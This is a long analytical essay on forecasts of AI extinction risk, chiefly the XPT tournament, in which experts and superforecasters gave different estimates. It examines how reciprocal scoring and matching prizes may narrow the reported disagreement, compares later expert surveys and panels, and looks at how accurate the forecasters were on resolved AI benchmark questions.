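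So something else probably contributed to the best predictors' low estimates. It might be the understanding that Clancy has in mind, or practice with small numbers. In the first stage, superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction by 2030 ran from zero to 21.9%, and their final median was 0.0001%. Someone who rarely writes down anything below 1% will overstate both her own belief and other people's, whatever she thinks of AI, although this would affect her score for predicting others much only if the organisers measured relative errors. Or the best predictors might be the people with the most friends among the superforecasters, who know the community's opinions and have come to share them. This would explain estimates near the superforecasters' median, but not ones below it.

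### Why weighting by the score narrows the range

Giving more weight to high scorers, or keeping only the top ones, would tend to narrow the published range of estimates even if every participant had answered honestly.

Suppose five honest forecasters believe the risk is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. As before, each predicts a median halfway between their own belief and the actual median of 1%, and the analyst scores their errors in percentage points. The forecasters at 20% and 5% score worst. If the analyst drops them, the highest remaining estimate is 10 times the lowest instead of 200 times. The median falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the mean falls from 5.3% to 0.53%.

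If the predictions and scores are in log-odds, the two worst predictors are the people who believe 20% and 0.1%. Dropping them leaves the median at 1% but narrows the range just as much. Using log-odds removes the bias towards low estimates, but the range still narrows because people who project their own views onto others will always score worse the further they are from the middle.

None of these five people had any reason to distort a forecast. So separating each person's own forecast from their prediction of other people's forecasts, as the XPT did, preserves disagreement only until someone uses those predictions to decide whose opinion counts.

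Giving high scorers' forecasts extra weight would still be justified if they know more about the risk. Hadshar makes this point but adds that there isn't enough evidence to establish a link between reciprocal scores and long-range accuracy, and leaves readers to decide.

### Does skill at predicting people go with skill at predicting events?

The main evidence that people who predict other forecasters well also predict outcomes well comes from short-run questions. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues say that scores on the two tasks are "highly correlated, at least in the short run", and cite the experiments they published in 2021.

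When a group's median forecast is close to the truth, some correlation between predicting the group well and predicting the outcome well is almost guaranteed. If forecasters put tomorrow's temperature at 20 degrees and it turns out to be 21, anyone who said 20 does well on both. Participants in the larger 2021 experiment also gave only one set of answers, which the researchers could compare with either the panel's forecasts or the outcomes. The XPT asked participants for both their own forecasts and their predictions of other people's, so someone could predict the others accurately and still hold an unusual view.

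When the median forecast is wrong, the link between predicting other forecasters well and predicting outcomes well can disappear. In the COVID-19 policy tournament, a forecaster who had perfectly predicted the teams' combined median for US deaths in 2021 would have been wrong by more than 200,000 deaths. Nobody knows whether the median forecast for AI extinction is close to the truth, so a correlation from questions where the median was close can't settle whether forecasters who predict others well are also more accurate about extinction risk.

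If people who predict others well are also better at predicting events, and if they give lower risk estimates, one might expect the most accurate forecasters to give lower risk estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked this more directly, using the 38 of 172 XPT questions whose answers are now known. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

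This doesn't prove that one of the two links is missing. Two traits can both correlate with a third but not with each other, as long as the squares of the two correlations add up to no more than 1. For example, if intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 with short-run accuracy and −0.5 with risk estimates, short-run accuracy and risk estimates could be uncorrelated. If the first correlation were 0.9, they could be uncorrelated only if the second were no stronger than about −0.44. Also, 38 questions may be too few to measure anyone's skill precisely enough to detect a modest relationship.

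Even so, the result removes the most natural reason to weight forecasts by the score. An analyst who wants to favour accurate forecasters can weight by accuracy directly, which gives her no reason to prefer low estimates to high ones. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such measures should be trusted only if they prove statistically useful, for instance by reducing bias or predicting objective indicators of the truth. In its 2023 announcement, the institute said it was still testing peer predictions as an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

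### An analysis that could separate the explanations

Researchers can study how much of the pattern comes from projection without waiting until 2100. They could start by comparing people whose own forecasts are equally far above and below the median in log-odds, and measuring their errors in log-odds too. With a median of 1%, they would compare people near 0.1% with people near 9%. If both groups project, the sceptics should underestimate the median by about as much as the worried people overestimate it. If the sceptics understand the debate better, their predictions should be closer to the median than the worried people's.

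A second analysis would rank people by how well they predicted others' answers to questions unrelated to the level of risk. The XPT included such questions, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. Answers to these questions don't cluster near zero as extinction forecasts do, and fear of AI should hardly affect them. If people who predicted others well on the long-run versions of these questions also gave low estimates of extinction, arithmetic would be a poor explanation of the link.

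Scoring each person only on predictions of the *other* group would also help. Clancy's argument is about understanding opponents, but the XPT's score also counts how well superforecasters predicted each other, which is where they had their advantage. If the link with low risk estimates disappeared without those predictions, superforecasters' familiarity with their own group would be a more likely cause than insight into their opponents.

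Hadshar, Clancy and the institute's announcement do not mention a control for distance from the median or a separate ranking based on unrelated questions. The comparison with short-run accuracy is the nearest substitute, but it tests a different skill. The institute has made raw data from the tournament available. If the data include each person's predictions of other people's forecasts, an outside researcher could run all three analyses.

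## Disagreement on AI risk where peers' forecasts earned nothing

If the prize for predicting peers' forecasts reduced disagreement about AI risk in the XPT, comparable people should disagree more without it. Three kinds of study allow a rough check: a two-month debate between people who worried about AI and people who didn't, a survey of AI researchers, and a standing panel of experts and forecasters. The gap in the debate was far wider than in the XPT, but most of the difference is probably due to whom the organisers invited.

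### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the debate in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had given notably good written reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find them, the organisers started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and looked for people they expected to put the chance above 10%.

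The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, and so did a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The XPT's question was slightly different. A fall to 4,000 people followed by a recovery would count as extinction in the XPT but not as a catastrophe here, and a permanent fall to 900,000 would count only here.

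Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week, so their forecasts did not affect their pay. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They still had to think about each other's views, because every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp and had to summarise what that person believed.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Log-odds gap |
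|---|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% | 5.81 |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% | 5.34 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 3.84 |
| At least one of several very bad AI outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.44 |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.20 |

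On the main question, the gap between the two groups narrowed by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%, so the two ranges still did not overlap.

The debate accounted for little of even this small narrowing. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo in theirs.

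### How much of the wide gap comes from recruitment

The first forecasts were 5.81 apart in log-odds, nearly three times the gap of 2.09 between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction in the XPT. Someone who believed the XPT's prize hid disagreement might take the larger gap as confirmation.

But the organisers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. Two people exactly at the recruitment thresholds of 1% and 10% would be 2.4 apart in log-odds. Suppose beliefs within each XPT group had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the guess used earlier in planning an experiment. The typical superforecaster among those below 1% would then say about 0.23%, and the typical expert among those above 10% about 18%. Selecting people this way would produce a gap of 4.5 without any change in anyone's opinion or pay. With a standard deviation of 2.5, it would produce the full 5.8.

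In the XPT, two groups of well-informed people spent two months together, with no prize for agreeing or for predicting each other, and finished with forecasts more than a hundredfold apart. This wide gap is not evidence that the XPT narrowed disagreement.

### What kept the camps apart

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the camps disagreed because they hadn't understood each other's case. They asked each camp for the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. For example, both camps gave the difficulty of killing every human as a reason for low estimates, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend as a reason for high ones.

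The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments was missing at least one. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that it left out the group's first argument, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. A person's forecast depends heavily on which of these they start from, so the sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

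The researchers also looked for cruxes, short-run events that would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and the organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for about an hour's work each. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each camp, learning the answer should shrink the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

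Someone with a very low estimate can't consistently think a crux is likely to raise it much. If a sceptic who says 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance that some discovery would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate today would have to be higher than 0.1%. The 5% is also for one crux at a time. The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might have a much larger effect.

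Lengthening the horizon and widening the definition did far more to bring the camps' forecasts together. The thousand-year question covered extinction through AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly across the millennium. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Because the thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, the separate effect of each change is unknown. Sceptics also saw danger in AI, and several said that a 1% risk was high.

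Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found a similar difference in what each side counts as evidence. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which future events would change their estimates of AI extinction risk, turned the answers into 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters rate them. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, such as an AI causing large-scale deaths and the response failing. Experts also gave weight to whether researchers had aligned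 advanced AI with human intentions, which mattered less to superforecasters. The samples are tiny, and every participant was either a worried expert or a fairly sceptical superforecaster, so the study can't separate the effects of profession and opinion.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign of new evidence. If so, peers' opinions influence forecasts even when no one is paid to predict those opinions.

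### AI researchers in 2023

Selected groups of 11 can't show how widely opinion varies across a whole profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of that variation. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey wasn't a contest, so researchers gained nothing by giving answers similar to their peers'.

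Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on which question they received, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was therefore below 10% on one version of the question and at least 10% on another. The XPT's AI experts had a median of 3%, but they were forecasting a narrower event, actual extinction by a fixed date.

The researchers' answers varied widely, both between optimists and pessimists and among the optimists themselves. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad, such as extinction. So about a third of all respondents were hopeful on balance but gave a risk that most XPT superforecasters would have found very high.

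Grace and colleagues also asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Only 10% said "a lot", although individual forecasts covered a very wide range of dates. Many researchers evidently thought they were closer to the middle than they were. This misjudgment would weaken a matching prize, as Lehmann's review suggests.

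The survey is more useful as evidence that wording affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to give probabilities for set years and the other half to give years for set probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task within 34 years, and the second within 17. The researchers also asked some people about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds like nearly the same milestone. The combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Part of that gap may arise because only the people asked about all occupations had to think through specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, beforehand.

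Opinion can also change quickly. Between two similar surveys a year apart, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any later study is likely to differ from it for that reason alone.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger exercise, in which it has asked both experts and superforecasters about AI catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists.

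Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. There are also prizes for good written reasons and for accuracy. The accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe. Such prizes could exaggerate disagreement, so the panel isn't a neutral baseline either.

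None of the questions in the first three surveys, in 2025, used peer-based scoring. The researchers planned to explore such methods, including reciprocal scoring, in later surveys for questions that no outside data can settle. Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is one such question. Peer-based scoring may therefore have determined some of the pay for the 2026 risk forecasts below.

Some of the 2025 questions did ask people to predict the panel's answers. One asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. One version of the paper wrongly reports this peer forecast as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked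 the institute for revising its text after readers pointed out the error.

The experts disagreed widely in 2025. Across questions where people could give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to differences between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If the answers followed a bell curve in log-odds, their standard deviation would be about 1.7, close to the 1.5 guessed for extinction forecasts.

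The panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

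| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2.53 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.65 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 1.69 |

For 2050 and 2100, the slow-scenario figures are close to the XPT superforecasters' medians of 0.73% and 2.1%, and the rapid-scenario figures are close to the XPT AI experts' medians of 5% and 12%. So a single group of experts in 2026 gave answers for the two scenarios that differed about as much as the two XPT groups' answers had. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits Peter McCluskey's view that much of the XPT dispute was about how powerful AI would become.

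The figures provide little evidence that experts become more alarmed when their pay depends less on their peers. Even on the assumption of rapid progress, the panel's median matched that of the XPT's experts for 2050 and was slightly lower for 2100. It was higher only for 2030, at 1% against 0.35%. However, the panel covers a broader range of professions, and 28% of its expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, while 42% of XPT experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Murphy and colleagues found that giving less weight to the panel respondents with those ties hardly changed the 2025 results, but the 2025 questions weren't about extinction or mass death.

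The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, the reverse of the XPT pattern, and the public's forecast was far below both.

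Experts and superforecasters also largely agree on timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Murphy and colleagues had also found the two groups mostly aligned in 2025, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. The groups can evidently agree on some questions about AI without being paid to predict each other's forecasts, though they disagreed widely in the XPT about rare and extreme outcomes.

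### Answer format can matter more than payment

Estimates of rare outcomes are also the most sensitive to how researchers ask for them. The public survey that accompanied the XPT is an extreme example. College graduates' median estimate of the risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude between its two answer formats.

The table compares this with other changes, including the effect of a strong matching prize in the two-group model.

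| What changes | Whose median | Median before and after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds with new examples instead of percentages | College graduates | 5% to 1 in 15 million | 13.6 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity instead of existential catastrophe | Sceptics in 2023 | 0.12% to 1% | 2.1 |
| Rapid AI progress instead of slow | Panel experts in 2026 | 2% to 10% | 1.7 |
| A matching prize with half the weight | XPT experts, in the model | 3% to 1.5% | 0.7 |

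Even if a prize had led the XPT's experts to report the superforecasters' median instead of their own view, their forecasts would have changed by only 2.1. The format changed the graduates' forecasts by more than six times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the danger for expert studies, because people who already have worked-out views are probably harder to anchor. But Grace and colleagues' results show that wording can affect AI researchers' answers, even on a subject they know well.

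An answer format that shifted everyone's estimates equally would leave the gap between the two groups unchanged, but a format may affect low estimates more. If the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had felt obliged to answer in whole percentages and had all rounded up to 1%, their log-odds gap with the concerned group would have fallen by 40%, from 5.34 to 3.21. The two-group model predicts the same reduction for a prize that makes up a quarter of forecasters' motivation. An organiser could therefore remove all payment for peer forecasts and still narrow the range of reported estimates through a poorly designed answer format.

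### Why these studies can't isolate the prize

A mild effect of the XPT's prize would be very hard to distinguish from the other influences on these gaps. If forecasters had given a tenth of their weight to matching, a true gap of about 2.6 in log-odds would have appeared as the reported 2.1. The adversarial collaboration's gap also moved by half a unit in two months, mostly for reasons unrelated to the study. Differences in recruitment, dates and definitions can each produce larger effects, and not all in the same direction. A strong effect would be easier to notice, but the results of all three kinds of study can be explained without one.

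All 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had also forecast in the XPT, which allows the nearest thing to a fair comparison. An analyst could compare each person's extinction forecast from 2022, when there was a prize for predicting peers, with their first forecast from April 2023, when there wasn't. A rise would mean little, because GPT-4 had just come out, the question was mostly broader, and people chosen for unusually low forecasts tend to give somewhat higher ones the next time, all of which would push forecasts up. If the forecasts fell anyway, that would be some evidence that the XPT's prize had kept the sceptics' forecasts closer to the experts'.

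## What resolved forecasts say about the two groups

A prize that draws forecasts toward a median does less harm if the median is close to the truth. Nobody can check this for extinction, but some of the XPT's shorter-range questions now have answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published participants' results on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both expected much less AI progress than occurred.

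For most of these forecasts, participants probably had no incentive to match other people's answers. Clancy describes prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and Hadshar says reciprocal scoring applied only to later dates. The results therefore show how good the groups' judgment was when the organisers rewarded accuracy.

### A tie made of opposite errors

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters with that of experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster 0.18 standard deviations above average would be more accurate than about 57% of forecasters.

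Although the two groups tied, the questions seem to have been informative enough to separate stronger forecasters from weaker ones. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who carefully judged it improbable scores about the same as one who just assumed it wouldn't happen.

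The two groups tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the main AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A different mix of questions might have put either group ahead.

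### The AI questions

The institute singles out four AI results. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

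| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Much higher score than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.98 |
| MMLU | Much higher score than expected | 7.2% | 25% | 1.46 |
| QuALITY | Much higher score than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.12 |
| IMO | Gold-level performance in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.39 |
| Average probability | | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but always below 50%. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, multiplying the probabilities gives all four outcomes about a 0.2% chance under the experts' forecasts and 0.003% under the superforecasters', a ratio of 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in large language models probably drove all four. If they amount to a single observation, the ratio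 is slightly less than 3 to 1, which is modest evidence. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four aren't the groups' whole record on AI.

The IMO result is the most striking of the four, but it depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one of the five had been harder, both companies could have missed gold with the same systems.

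On MATH, however, forecasters repeated an earlier mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 paper, reports that in an experiment Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH, with results in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

The groups disagreed less on these four near-term questions than on AI extinction by 2100, where the log-odds gap was 2.09. Part of their agreement on the near-term questions was shared error. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk.

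### Whether combining the groups helped

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the institute. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The gain is a good reason to use a median instead of one person's opinion, but it doesn't show that mixing experts with superforecasters beats using either group alone, because a median taken within one group also cancels individual errors.

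Combining two groups' forecasts helps most when one is too high and the other too low. On the four AI questions and the two climate questions above, both groups erred in the same direction, so any forecast between theirs would have been less accurate than the closer group's and more accurate than the other's. If each AI question is treated as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier penalty is 1.17 for the experts, 1.64 for the superforecasters and 1.39 for the midpoint between them. On climate technology, the superforecasters would have beaten the midpoint. A compromise therefore limits the error for a reader who doesn't know in advance which group to trust.

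A matching prize would have made the AI forecasts look more certain without making them much more accurate. In the two-group model, if half of each forecaster's motivation had come from matching, the superforecasters' IMO forecast would have improved slightly, from 2.3% to 3.6%, but the other group's forecast, which was the more useful warning, would have fallen from 8.6% to 5.6%.

### Short-run accuracy and fear of AI

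The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median forecasts of risk by 2100. It found correlations close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship. The margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.15 with all 169 participants, about ±0.19 with the 111 who finished the tournament, and nearly ±0.4 with the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question. Noise in the accuracy scores also makes a real relationship harder to detect. If half of the variation in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which is within the margin of error even with all 169 participants.

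The overall score may also measure the wrong skill, since someone can score well on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons while knowing little about AI. Scoring only the AI questions would mainly pick out participants who expected fast AI progress in 2022, because progress was faster than most people expected. Those participants probably gave higher risk estimates too, since both answers depend on how powerful a person expects AI to become. A correlation between accuracy on AI questions and higher risk estimates therefore wouldn't show that these people understood the danger better. Questions on which AI fell short of expectations would help separate good judgment from optimism about the technology.

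### Expert medians in 2025 and 2026

Experts have raised some of their forecasts since these misses, but their medians on several prominent measures are still too low.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two correct answers.

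The panel was also too cautious in spring 2026, when it forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result METR had measured when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, the institute reports, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

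Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd is a member of the panel and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his choice of comparisons may favour people who expected fast progress. But he says his own forecasts also underestimated it.

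He explains his errors by noting that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. A forecast between two scenarios can be a sensible summary of uncertainty and still describe a future that fits neither, and so can a median that falls between two camps.

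Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in forecasts from an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The record supports raising a typical expert median on AI progress, but not by a fixed amount for every question.

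Experts' and superforecasters' views have also moved closer together as evidence has come in. The panel twice estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is "technology of the century" and 9 is "technology of the millennium". Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. If a prize for matching the other group's forecasts had narrowed it, the experts' average would probably have fallen.

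### From AI progress to extinction

Underestimating AI's capabilities does not necessarily mean underestimating extinction risk, because that risk also depends on what happens once powerful AI exists. The survey after the XPT allows a rough estimate of how much that matters. Even assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who answered it gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. This was half of what the experts gave for AI extinction without that assumption.

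In the 2023 debate, sceptics and concerned participants almost agreed on how likely AI was to outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by more than a factor of 100. They also disagreed about how soon AI would overtake humans, but most of their dispute must have been about other things.

A forecaster can be badly wrong about mathematics benchmarks and still be right about whether developers can align AI systems with human intentions. The same forecaster could also be right about how these systems will be deployed, including how much control companies and governments hand over to them, and about whether people would notice a dangerous failure and stop it in time.

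Faster progress could raise or lower the risk. It leaves less time for safety research and for governments to prepare, but it can also make people take the danger seriously sooner, which is why three of the concerned participants in 2023 lowered their estimates. High benchmark scores also don't translate directly into effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

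A better argument for raising low extinction estimates is that the sceptics' forecasts on AI benchmarks and on extinction may rest on the same assumption. In the debate, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption failed on AI benchmarks, so they have some reason to trust it less on AI extinction. If a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% decides there is a 10% chance that her approach to AI is wrong and the experts' 3% is right, her estimate should rise to 0.64%. If she thinks the chance is 50%, it should rise to 1.7%.

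But she also has reasons to keep the assumption. Predicting no change worked well overall across the 38 questions, and the experts who expected faster change were further off on climate technology. The experts underestimated AI progress too, so the same reasoning might push their estimates above 3%. The benchmark results can justify more doubt about every number in the range without showing which one is right.

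More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, a log-odds gap of 2.28, which is slightly larger than the gap on extinction by 2100. If Bostrom does affirm it, the odds that experts are the better guides to AI timelines should rise ninefold, but if he doesn't, they should fall by only about 8%.

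## How policymakers should read the numbers

The two groups put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and 0.38%, figures that are easy to misread. Policymakers can't wait until 2100 to learn which group was right, and the groups' similar accuracy on short-run questions doesn't settle which estimate to trust.

### What a published figure describes

Even people who know the XPT well can mix up its figures. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he thought the medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from all causes, so he overstated the experts' AI median by a factor of 2 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 2.6.

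The choice of event can reverse a ranking of threats. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. For extinction, they put nuclear weapons at 0.074% and AI at 0.38%. An official who asks which threat is bigger will get a different answer depending on whether "bigger" means more likely to kill a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone.

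The medians for separate causes of extinction don't have to sum to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroids sum to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. The total may include causes other than these four, and the forecaster who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another. Subtracting the AI median of 0.38% from 1% therefore doesn't give the risk from everything except AI.

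Comparisons with figures from outside the tournament need the same care. Toby Ord's 10% for AI is not directly comparable to the experts' 3%, because it covers the period to 2120 and includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive.

The XPT's headline medians summarize participants' own forecasts. A peer forecast predicts what other people will forecast, so an official who quotes one as the chance of the event makes an error that later calculations can't correct.

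### How a summary can hide the disagreement

An office that wants a single figure for AI extinction risk has to combine the two medians. Their plain average is 1.69%. Weighting them by the number of people who answered, 88 superforecasters and 29 experts, gives 1.03%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two groups' odds multiplied together, gives 1.07%.

Each method turns an eightfold disagreement into one number, even if no forecaster adjusts their forecast to win a prize. A minister who reads "about 1%" can't tell whether the groups said 0.38% and 3% or whether all 117 people said 1%.

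The head-count average gives superforecasters 75% of the weight only because they made up 75% of the participants who answered the question. Clancy also put 3-in-4 confidence in them on biological risk, but he gave reasons for that weight.

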